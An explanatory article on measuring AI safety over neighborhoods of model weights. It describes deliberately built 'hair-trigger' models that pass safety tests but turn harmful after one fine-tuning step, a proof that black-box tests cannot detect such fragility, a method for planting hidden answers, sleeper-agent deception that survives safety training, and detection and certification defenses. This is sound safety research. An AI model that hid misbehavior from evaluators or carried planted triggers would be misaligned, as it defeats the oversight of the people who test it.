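# AI alignment as a property of a neighborhood of models, not a single set of weights

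## What it means for a model to be safe in a neighborhood

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and avoid doing harm. Researchers usually test the alignment of a large language model, a program that answers or continues text, by giving one finished model a set of requests and counting the bad answers. After the test, the model changes when its developer updates it, a customer adapts it to a trade, or someone compresses it to fit a cheaper computer. Each change produces a slightly different model that nobody tested. One response is to require safe behavior from a whole neighborhood, meaning the set of models near a given one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a region that a model can sit inside or drift out of.

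### Weights, activations and how people change them

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves afterwards. Listed in a fixed order, they form a point $\theta$ (theta) in a space, so two models can be near or far apart. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its weights and a particular input. They differ for every input, and whoever runs the model can alter them during the computation without changing the weights.

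Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each training step calculates how badly the model predicts the desired answers (the loss) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Full fine-tuning can shift every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 LoRA trains two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total, 256 times fewer, and adds their product to the original matrix. Quantization involves no training. It saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values (16, for instance), which moves nearly every weight a little.

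In refusal training, developers teach a model to decline dangerous requests by showing it such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. They then test the model by sending it harmful requests and recording the attack success rate, which is the share it complies with, so a lower rate is safer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" for changes to weights or activations that can undermine such safeguards, including changes made in good faith.

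### One point, three neighborhoods

The safety score $S(\theta)$ is the share of test cases on which the model with weights $\theta$ behaves safely. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes it by having a judge mark each answer 0 or 1 and averaging the marks. When the test consists only of harmful requests, $S$ is one minus the attack success rate. Under the ordinary definition, a model is safe if $S(\theta)$ is high, say at least 0.95, at the single point $\theta$. A neighborhood definition also depends on $S$ at other points, and it comes in three forms.

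A worst-case neighborhood requires every model within a radius $r$ to be safe. Its score is the lowest one anywhere in the ball of radius $r$ around $\theta$:

$$S_{\text{worst}}(\theta, r) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le r} S(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ (delta) is a change to the weights and $\|\delta\|$ is its length. The safety condition fails if even one model in the ball is bad.

An average-case neighborhood requires randomly perturbed models to be safe on average. One adds random noise of typical size $\sigma$ to the weights, many times over, and takes the mean score:

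$$S_{\text{avg}}(\theta, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[\,S(\theta + \delta)\,]$$

A reachable neighborhood contains only the models $R(\theta, b)$ that a given actor can produce with a given method and a budget $b$, for example everything that someone could get from up to 500 steps of LoRA on a certain kind of data:

$$S_{\text{reach}}(\theta, b) = \min_{\theta' \in R(\theta, b)} S(\theta')$$

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives a definition of the reachable type. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold. A model has strong resistance if no number of training steps on harmful data pushes it over the threshold, and weak resistance if crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. For weak resistance, the quantity to measure is the radius, counted in steps. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026)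 defines alignment after an update using a budget of one step, the smallest of any interest.

Experiments can settle some of these forms better than others. Random sampling estimates a mean well. A minimum is harder to estimate, because a search gives only an upper bound on it, and failing to find a bad model is weak evidence that none exists. Only a certificate, a proved lower bound, rules out bad models that nobody has found. Chen and colleagues compare rough versions of all three forms at equal distance from the original model, using random directions, the most damaging direction an optimizer could find, and the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. The optimizer's result is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case score. The reachable form has the same difficulty. A single arbitrary training setting could make a weak model look robust, so Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings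 for most pairs of model and attack.

### Two invented models

Two hypothetical models, A and B, have only two weights each, so each model is a point in a plane and the ball of radius 1 around it is a disc. Both models score 0.99 when tested. The score is also 0.99 throughout the disc around A, except in a circle of radius 0.1 centered 0.4 from A, where it is 0.05. Around B, the score is 0.99 out to a distance of 0.7 and 0.60 from there to the edge of the disc.

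At radius 1, the worst-case scores are 0.05 for A and 0.60 for B. For the average-case scores, we take the noise to be uniform over the disc. The pit covers $0.1^2$, or 1%, of the disc, so A averages $0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.98$. The safe inner part of B covers $0.7^2$, or 49%, so B averages $0.49 \times 0.99 + 0.51 \times 0.60 \approx 0.79$.

To calculate the reachable scores, suppose each training step moves a model by 0.01. Training on harmful examples moves A straight through the pit, training on harmless examples moves A in the opposite direction, and both move B outward. The actor can stop at any step and keep the resulting model.

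| Requirement | A | B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, original weights | 0.99 | 0.99 | tie |
| Worst-case neighborhood, radius 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | B |
| Average-case neighborhood, radius 1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | A |
| Reachable neighborhood, 20 steps on either kind of data | 0.99 | 0.99 | tie |
| Reachable neighborhood, 80 steps on harmless data | 0.99 | 0.60 | A |
| Reachable neighborhood, 80 steps on harmful data | 0.05 | 0.60 | B |

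So a business that wants to adapt a model to its own paperwork should prefer A, and a developer who worries about saboteurs should prefer B. The size of the radius matters as much as the form. At radius 0.25 the two models tie even in the worst case, and at radius 0.5 B leads by 0.99 to 0.05. With two weights, the pit takes up a hundredth of the disc. With billions of weights, a pit can be so small a share of the neighborhood that random noise would almost never land in it, and still lie in the path of training.

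Pairs like this have been built with real models. Bakman and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and trained a second version of it to look safe and then fail after an update. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the original scored 0.975 and the altered version 0.954. After each took a single training step on 32 harmless examples, the original scored 0.973 and the altered version 0.085. Bakman and colleagues built this fragility deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces it. The result shows that the ordinary test can miss such a difference, but not how often such differences occur.

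*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found smaller disagreements in models that nobody had sabotaged. Four popular chat models had attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5% on 520 harmful prompts. LLaMA2-7B-chat did best, failing on one prompt, while LLaMA3-8B-instruct failed on two. But when Peng and colleagues averaged over random changes to the weights, LLaMA3 came first. A gap of one prompt is weak evidence for a ranking, so for models this close, the neighborhood score provides most of the information.

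### Why a radius needs a unit and a condition

Every model fails the worst-case definition if the radius is large enough, because any harmful model with the same number and arrangement of weights is a finite distance away. For LLaMA2-7B-chat, one such model is LLaMA2-7B, the version from before alignment training, which has a much higher attack success rate. Peng and colleagues evaluated models along the straight line between the two. A claim that a model is safe in a neighborhood is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the neighborhood's size.

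A change to a model's weights should be measured relative to the size of the weights it alters. If one layer's weights have a total length of 100 and another's have a total length of 1, a change of length 0.5 is tiny in the first layer and drastic in the second. Peng and colleagues therefore scale each random change to the layer in which it occurs, so that 0.5 always means a change half as large as the layer. They stop at 0.5 because larger changes break the models completely. This unit suits random noise, but for changes made by an attacker or a customer, training steps or money are better predictors of what will happen. Distance between weights is also a flawed measure because the same model can be written with different weights.

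The ball also contains ruined models, which produce nonsense. Counting these as failures would make any model look dangerous. Hossain and colleagues saw this when they searched for training settings that made models as harmful as possible and put no other limit on the search. Under full fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and change), came out as very harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to help with an attack and have little help to give. They therefore count only those changed models that lose at most 10% of their original exam score. In the notation above, the minimum runs only over changes that satisfy

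$$U(\theta + \delta) \ge 0.9\,U(\theta)$$

where $U$ is the usefulness score. The 10% is a choice, and Hossain and colleagues grant that an attacker may not always need the rest of the model intact. Someone who wants a machine for writing threats can do without its chemistry. The condition also differs from one in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which requires a protected model to remain about as useful as the unprotected one before anyone attacks it. That guards against defenses that work by wrecking the model. The condition on the changed model guards against attacks that only appear to work.

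### If the weights never change

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers and never alters them, people only ever use the model at $\theta$. The required radius in weights is then zero, and the neighborhood definition reduces to the ordinary one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* overstates the case when it says that a model with easily removable safeguards is "fundamentally unsafe" no matter how it behaves in use, because the model's safety also depends on who has the access needed to remove them.

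Most models are changed after release, however. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers fine-tune released models to improve their abilities or adapt them to a field, most often when the weights are open. Many companies that keep their weights private still sell customers a fine-tuning service. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control how others change them. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an analysis by the European think tank CFG, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of variants from which someone has deliberately stripped the safeguards. Safety may also degrade without anyone intending to change the model's behavior. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, noise in weights or activations, and hardware faults among the possible causes. An operator who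 quantizes a model to save memory is running a model that the developer may never have tested.

Chen and colleagues add an argument that applies even when the weights are frozen. Let $W$ be the embedding layer, the model's first matrix, which maps an input $x$ to activations $Wx$. Changing the weights by $\delta_W$ gives activations $Wx + \delta_W x$, while changing the input by $\delta_x$ gives $Wx + W\delta_x$. Because $W$ can produce any activations, some change to the input has exactly the same effect as the change to the weights. So if a small change to the first layer makes the model misbehave, an altered input will do the same with the original weights. This is a reason to suspect the model, but it doesn't show that a user could make it misbehave, since $\delta_x$ need not correspond to any text a user could type.

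### Harmful models can be stable too

Stability is only as valuable as the behavior it preserves, and all three forms of the neighborhood definition require a high score, not just a constant one. A model that scores 0.02 everywhere in a ball is perfectly stable but fails all three. Stable bad behavior is still a real concern, because some of the evidence suggests that bad behavior is more stable than good behavior.

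*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to keep the behavior they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, and that aligned models return to it quickly when someone trains them in the opposite direction. In its experiment, training a model back to the previous portion of alignment data gave a lower loss than training it forward to the next portion, for every model and dataset. Planted misbehavior can also persist through training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models with a hidden trigger for deceptive behavior kept it through all the standard kinds of safety training, and one kind taught them to conceal it better. Another group, He and colleagues, trained a model to cheat by following wrong hints in exam questions. Among questions the model could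 answer correctly without a hint, the hint led it to a wrong answer 70.3% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 5.9%, but they found that such fine-tuning often suppresses a behavior only shallowly, so that further training brings it back. A claim that a bad behavior has been removed therefore needs its own radius, meaning how far the model can be changed before the behavior returns.

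Harm is not always the stable state. When researchers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, it sometimes starts to misbehave on unrelated matters as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found this wider misbehavior to be brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this was largely an effect of how long the example answers were. With the lengths evened out, researchers could push the models into misbehavior and out again repeatedly, so neither state was stable.

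A developer wants a model that is hard to make worse and easy to make better. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, offers some evidence that a model can be both. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training without those rewards. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on health and mental health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the rewarded model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09. The rewarded model was therefore harder to make worse by prompting and about as easy to make better, but these results don't show that the same holds across a neighborhood of models, which differ in their weights.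 In a separate test, the rewarded model also held up better under harmful fine-tuning, but the comparison model in that test had not gone through the same stage of training, and the extra training alone might account for the difference.

Being easy to correct matters because the developer may have got the model's values wrong. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, ranks safety ahead of the model's own ethics, chiefly because Anthropic worries that its attempts to instill good values will fail. A developer with that worry has reason to keep some of a model's traits changeable.

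### Refusal is only part of alignment

Most studies of changed models measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. Refusals are easy to count, but the count can be wrong. Peng and colleagues searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. The unaligned LLaMA2-7B sometimes just repeated the instructions at the top of the conversation, which contained such phrases, so the software recorded a refusal. Hossain and colleagues use a finer measure that also considers how specific and convincing an answer is, but it too concerns compliance with harmful requests.

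A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score on such a test at every radius, but few people would call it aligned. Anthropic's constitution calls for honesty, good judgment and real help, and treats needless refusal as a drawback. A model that has one of these qualities does not reliably have the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that, across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, a model's rank on one alignment test poorly predicted its rank on another. The average correlation was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Their rewarded model refused more often on the alignment tests than the comparison model did (23.9% of cases against 13.2%). But it also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when only questions that neither model refused were counted, so a count of refusals would miss most of the improvement.

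A radius measured for refusal may therefore not hold for honesty. Bakman and colleagues are among the few who have tested both. They gave their fragile Llama model one training step on harmless examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. In the refusal experiment, this step lowered the score on AdvBench from 0.954 to 0.223. In the honesty experiment, the same kind of step lowered the share of correct answers to trivia questions only from 0.549 to 0.526.

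## Proof that testing one model cannot show how its neighbors behave

The fragile Llama model did well on the ordinary test but failed after a single training step on harmless examples. Bakman and colleagues proved that for some models, no black-box test, however long, can detect such fragility. A black-box test is any test that sends inputs to a model and examines only the outputs.

### Aligned now, and aligned after one step

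Let $O$ be a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input $x$ and an output $y$ that the model must not give in reply. One pair might be a request for bomb-making instructions together with a usable set of instructions. A model $f_\theta$ is statically aligned if it produces none of these pairs:

$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in O$$

The second definition adds an update. Let $V$ be a set of training examples, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $\alpha$ the step size, which sets how far one training step moves the weights. A step of gradient descent produces the new weights

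$$\theta^+ = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta; V)$$

where the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. The model is robustly aligned for $V$ if the updated model is still statically aligned, whatever the step size $\alpha \ge 0$. A step size of zero changes nothing, so robust alignment includes static alignment. If the actor can stop at any point, a model that fails at this one-step budget also fails at every larger one.

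Both definitions are stricter than anything used in practice. A single forbidden answer disqualifies a model, so even the original Llama model, which scores 0.975 on AdvBench, is not aligned in this sense. "Whatever the step size" also includes steps large enough to ruin any model. However, the proof doesn't depend on that clause, because it produces a failure at any step size chosen in advance.

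### Two weights that compute the same thing and learn differently

The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the output $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$. The model returns $x$ for every input both when $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and when $(a, b) = (10, 0.1)$, so no black-box test can distinguish the two.

We now train each model for one step on the input $x = 1$ with target 0, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.001. Both models output 1, so the error is 1. The gradient for $a$ is therefore $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is $a$, so each weight changes in proportion to the other's value.

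| | Model (1, 1) | Model (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Change in $a$ | −0.001 | −0.0001 |
| Change in $b$ | −0.001 | −0.01 |
| Output after the step | 0.998 | 0.900 |

The lopsided model's output moves about 50 times as far. Starting from $(100, 0.01)$, the same step would take the output from 1 to about −9, far past the target. The output moves by roughly $0.001 \times (a^2 + b^2)$, but we can learn only the product $ab$ from the outputs.

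Training this tiny model can only push its output down, toward the target or past it. Planting an arbitrary answer to a different question takes at least two hidden units (numbers computed between input and output). Consider a model with two inputs that returns the first, $x_1$, and ignores the second, $x_2$. The plain version copies the inputs into its hidden units and passes on the first one. A rewritten version computes

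$$h_1 = 10x_1 - 500x_2, \qquad h_2 = 500x_2, \qquad f = 0.1h_1 + 0.1h_2$$

The terms in $x_2$ cancel, so this version also returns $x_1$. Both versions are then trained for one step on the question $(1, 0)$, again with target 0. In the plain version, the answers to that question and to another question, $(1, 1)$, both fall from 1 to 0.998. In the rewritten version, the answer to $(1, 0)$ falls to 0.900, but the answer to $(1, 1)$ rises from 1 to 5.900, because the step lowers the weight on $h_1$ from 0.1 to 0.09 and the large terms in $x_2$ no longer cancel. With any other nonzero number $k$ in place of 500, the new answer to $(1, 1)$ is about $0.9 + k/100$. Whoever chooses $k$ therefore chooses how the model will answer $(1, 1)$ after the update, and the model's answers before the update are the same for every $k$.

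### The first theorem

Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write the last linear layer of a network as a product $W_2 W_1$ and insert an invertible matrix $A$ together with its inverse:

$$W_1' = A W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 A^{-1}, \qquad W_2' W_1' = W_2 W_1$$

The outputs stay the same for every input, but the gradients change. The paper shows that, for a given update set, step size and forbidden pair, some $A$ makes the updated model give exactly the forbidden output. Static alignment therefore doesn't imply robust alignment.

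Therefore, no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. Suppose one model is robust and its rewritten twin is not. Their outputs are identical, so any test must return the same result for both, and that result is wrong for one of them. This is true whatever prompts the test uses, and even if it measures the exact probabilities of the outputs.

The theorem requires the model to make some error on the update data, since otherwise the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. The network's representation of the forbidden question must also overlap with that of the update data without being parallel to it. In the two-weight model all inputs are parallel, which is why its output could only fall. The written proof uses squared error and updates only the last two layers; Bakman and colleagues state that it extends to other losses but do not work through the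 extension. The proof also starts by replacing the network with a simpler approximation, so it does not rewrite a language model as it stands. Language models do contain suitable pairs of matrices, though. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point to the "key" and "query" matrices, which a model uses to compute how relevant words are to each other.

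The order of choices matters more than any of these conditions. The proof fixes the update data first and then finds a model that is treacherous under that update. It does not produce one model that is treacherous under every update, so it does not apply if someone picks the update data after receiving the model and keeps the choice secret.

How fragile a model is also depends on the update rule. Fine-tuning commonly uses Adam, which in its simplest form moves every weight by the same amount, however large its gradient. Under that rule the pair $(10, 0.1)$ becomes $(9.999, 0.099)$ and the output falls to 0.990. That drop is about five times as large as for $(1, 1)$, compared with 50 times under gradient descent, so Adam shrinks the difference without removing it. *LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) proves that the difference also arises in LoRA, a widely used method that multiplies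 two thin matrices as the example multiplies two weights. Equivalent pairs of matrices receive different updates under both gradient descent and Adam. The paper also introduces a rule whose effect on the product does not depend on how the product is split between the matrices. The rule was designed for faster learning, not safety, but a customer who trained with it would be immune to this trick in the LoRA matrices.

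### How much a model can hide

The second theorem concerns a model's amount of misalignment, defined as the number of forbidden pairs it produces. Bakman and colleagues' bound shows that if the rewritten layer has $h$ hidden units, a single update can bring out any $m \le h - 1$ forbidden pairs at once from a model that produced none. Each pair adds one linear equation that the rewriting must satisfy, and each hidden unit adds one unknown. A layer with 4,096 hidden units could therefore hold up to 4,095 planted answers.

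The number can grow without limit only if the layer also receives more features as it gets wider. Otherwise the forbidden questions stop being independent, and the equations conflict. The number is also a poor measure of harm because each exact question and answer is counted separately, whereas a language model that has acquired a general habit of lying will also give false answers to questions nobody planted.

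To test the prediction on a language model, Bakman and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B memorize random strings that were to surface only after an update. They counted a string as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 after it. They changed the number of trainable weights by varying the rank of the LoRA matrices from 2 to 16, and the largest number of strings they could hide rose roughly linearly. This agrees with the theorem, but the evidence is only four data points from one model. It shows that more trainable weights can hide more strings, and the claim that larger models hide more misbehavior is an extrapolation.

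### Language models that fail after one step

The main experiments added a second model, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral. Bakman and colleagues simulated the harmless update during training and made separate fragile versions of both models for three kinds of alignment:

- For jailbreak safety, they used AdvBench and two more sets of prompts, Aegis2.0 and HarmfulQA, with a second model judging each answer safe or unsafe.
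- For honesty, they measured the share of correct answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions.
- For privacy, they used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that the model is supposed to have forgotten. Here the score measures how much it still reveals, so lower is better.

The update was again a single step, on examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers.

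| Test | Fragile Llama, before | After | Fragile Mistral, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 0.929 | 0.543 | 0.954 | 0.542 |
| AdvBench | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.044 |
| HarmfulQA | 0.947 | 0.427 | 0.975 | 0.460 |
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.062 | 0.614 | 0.126 |
| Natural Questions | 0.469 | 0.134 | 0.385 | 0.190 |
| TOFU, facts revealed | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The same update changed the two original models' scores by at most 0.05. Before the update, the original Mistral scored only 0.852 on AdvBench, so anyone choosing between the two versions by that test would have picked the sabotaged one.

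The Llama version built for the privacy test kept nearly all its other knowledge after the step. It answered questions about real authors as well as before (0.949 both times) and lost almost nothing on general facts (0.933 to 0.927). Further harmless training did not repair the damage. After 200 training steps on Alpaca examples that had not been used to build it, the fragile Llama model had recovered only to 0.317 on AdvBench.

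The trick has limits. When Bakman and colleagues tried to build models that would fail after a step ten times smaller, the Llama version scored 0.54 on AdvBench before any update, so the ordinary test would have caught it. The update data also mattered. One step on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, left the fragile Llama model at 0.923 on AdvBench and the fragile Mistral at 0.853, and neither revealed any of the private facts. But a step of math training did make a Llama version built for a step ten times larger give harmful answers on AdvBench. Their average rating from a second judge, which scores harmfulness from 1 to 5, rose from 1.03 to 4.85.

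These models do not behave exactly like the originals, because Bakman and colleagues did not build them by the rewriting in the proof. The fragile Llama model scored 0.929 on Aegis2.0 where the original scored 0.970, and a thorough enough test might tell the two apart. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a saboteur can get a model to pass any fixed benchmark by adding that benchmark to the training data. That works for a public benchmark, but a tester with private questions has a better chance of detecting these models than the ones in the theorem, which behave identically to the originals.

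### Whether ordinary training produces such models

The theorem proves that treacherous models exist, but it doesn't prove that anyone will come across one by accident. There are good reasons to think that training doesn't produce the exact rewriting used in the proof. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that training with infinitely small steps leaves the difference between the squared sizes of neighboring layers unchanged. In the two-weight model this difference is $a^2 - b^2$, which is 0 for $(1, 1)$ and 99.99 for $(10, 0.1)$. Common ways of setting the initial weights make the difference small, so it stays small under this kind of training.

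Real training steps have a finite size, so each can change the balance by an amount of the order of the step size squared, as *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) notes. In the example above, one step shrinks the difference by one part in a million. Ordinary training also computes each gradient from a few randomly chosen examples, and Ziyin and colleagues show that this randomness drives the difference toward zero in the two-weight model. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights toward zero, speeds this up. For deeper networks, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, find that training without weight decay tends toward equal gradients in every layer. In the two-weight model, equal gradients again mean that $a$ and $b$ have the same size.

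All this work studies idealized training, and it applies only to lopsided weights. The fragile language models became fragile in a different way, so balanced layers don't rule out that kind of fragility. Bakman and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce failures this extreme, but they suspect that milder ones, such as safety that erodes over many harmless updates, do arise naturally. Their own unaltered models held up after one step, which is mildly reassuring.

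The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a black-box test still has some value as evidence, depending on who made the model. If the developer had no motive to sabotage the model, a good score is some evidence of how its near neighbors behave, because models that test well but have badly behaved neighbors seem to take deliberate work to build. The same score is much weaker evidence when the model comes from an unknown uploader, because a saboteur could publish a model that passes every public test and wait for someone to fine-tune it.

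### What weights and test updates can add

The proof depends on the tester having no access to the weights. Someone who can see that a pair is $(10, 0.1)$ can replace it with $(1, 1)$ before training, which changes no output but makes the model respond to training as the balanced one does. Access to the weights also lets the tester compute gradients and so predict the effect of an update. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula for how one small step changes the probability of an aligned answer. One of its terms measures how strongly training on one text changes the model's output on another. In the two-weight model this term is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the balanced pair and 100.01 for the lopsided one. The formula holds only for small steps, and it assumes that these influences keep roughly the same pattern during training.

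Other methods search a model's internals for signs of tampering, but they may catch only some planted behaviors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the model it came from. An automated investigator given these differences identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, but broad chat training left little or no trace. A saboteur could presumably mix the planted behavior into such training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for inputs on which a suspect model computes something that a clean reference copy does not. This method suits backdoors, which special inputs trigger, but it may find nothing when only an update triggers the behavior. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes earlier work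 which found that spare capacity in a model may hide poisoned training well enough to defeat analysis of its weights. The second theorem depends on the same spare capacity.

A tester can check more directly by updating a copy of the model and testing the copy. One step takes very little compute. A single step on Alpaca or Dolly would have exposed both fragile models on AdvBench, but one on math problems would have missed most of the danger. Testers should therefore try several kinds of data and several step sizes, preferably ones the model's maker could not predict. Even then, the results show only how the model behaves after the updates they tried.

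A developer who makes every update itself can simply test each new version before releasing it. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) adds a check at that point, which measures how much harmless fine-tuning usually changes a model's internal representations and flags any update that changes them much more. Neither precaution covers the versions that other people make once the weights are public.

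## Guarantees proved for a given radius

The theorem of Bakman and colleagues rules out guarantees based only on a model's outputs. A tester who can also change the weights can sometimes prove a lower bound on the safety score for every weight change up to a stated size. The best-known way to prove such a bound comes from image recognition, where it was used for changes to the image, with the weights fixed.

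### Averaging over noise

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" and "truck". An adversary can often make it choose the wrong class by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier into one with a provable defense against such changes. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise shifts each pixel value by its own random amount, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$.

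Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat", and an adversary then moves the picture by a distance $d$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of "cat" answers can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the lowest value it could take. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's move, with "cat" on the near side. Since 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its center, that boundary must be $1.28\sigma$ away. Moving the picture brings it $d$ closer to the boundary, and the share of "cat" answers falls to

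$$\Phi(1.28 - d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. This reaches one half at $d = 1.28\sigma$, and up to that distance "cat" remains the most common answer. For any share $p$ above one half, the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. No one can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier, because its real boundary might be the flat one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method classified 49% of test pictures correctly with a guarantee against every change of length up to 0.5, and 12% with a guarantee up to length 3. (A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a scale of 255.) The noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures,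 to 67% for the classifier tuned for length 0.5 and 44% for the one tuned for length 3.

The noise is much longer than the changes it protects against. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, the setting behind the 0.5 guarantee, therefore has a length of about $0.25 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 97$, nearly 200 times the certified radius. The gap is much larger for a language model, which has far more weights than an image has numbers.

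### From pictures to weights

Chen and colleagues leave the input alone and add the noise to the weights. The quantity they average is the safety score, so the smoothed score is the average-case score $S_{\text{avg}}(\theta, \sigma)$ with Gaussian noise. They say that a model has a $\sigma$-basin if noise of that size costs it almost nothing:

$$S(\theta) - S_{\text{avg}}(\theta, \sigma) \le \tau$$

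where $\tau$ (tau) is a small tolerance. With $\tau = 0.05$, a model that scores 0.99 and averages 0.95 under noise has a $\sigma$-basin, and one that averages 0.90 does not.

Because this test changes the weights, it can tell apart the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, which no black-box test can. If we add noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ to each weight and feed in $x = 1$, the output typically varies by about 0.07 for $(1, 1)$ and 0.5 for $(10, 0.1)$.

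Now let someone change the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, a distance $d$ away. Two bounds limit how far the smoothed score can fall. The weak bound is a straight line:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(\theta', \sigma) \ge S_{\text{avg}}(\theta, \sigma) - \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

The strong bound is the bell-curve argument from image classifiers, applied to weights:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(\theta', \sigma) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(S_{\text{avg}}(\theta, \sigma)\big) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

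The weak bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed score, which is the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derived the guarantee for images this way. The smoothed score falls fastest when half the noise lands on each side of the flat boundary. When the score is close to 1, the boundary is far away and the score falls more slowly, and the strong bound uses this slower rate. If the model has a $\sigma$-basin, adding the noise lowers the score by at most $\tau$, so the total drop from $S(\theta)$ is at most $\tau$ plus the drop the bound allows.

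### A radius for Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues work an example for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7.6 billion weights. With $\sigma = 0.003$, its smoothed safety score on AdvBench is at least 0.9. They established such figures by sampling 100,000 times and computing a lower limit that holds with 99% confidence, so the guarantee carries a small statistical risk of being wrong. From 0.9, the two bounds give:

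| Distance between the weights | Weak bound on the smoothed score | Strong bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.02 |

These distances are far shorter than the noise. Each of the 7.6 billion weights shifts by about 0.003, so the total length of the noise is about $0.003 \times \sqrt{7.6 \text{ billion}} \approx 260$. (Chen and colleagues give 251, which corresponds to 7 billion weights.) The model gives safe answers 90% of the time after a random move of length 260, but the bound guarantees only 50% after a deliberate move of length 0.0038, about 68,000 times shorter.

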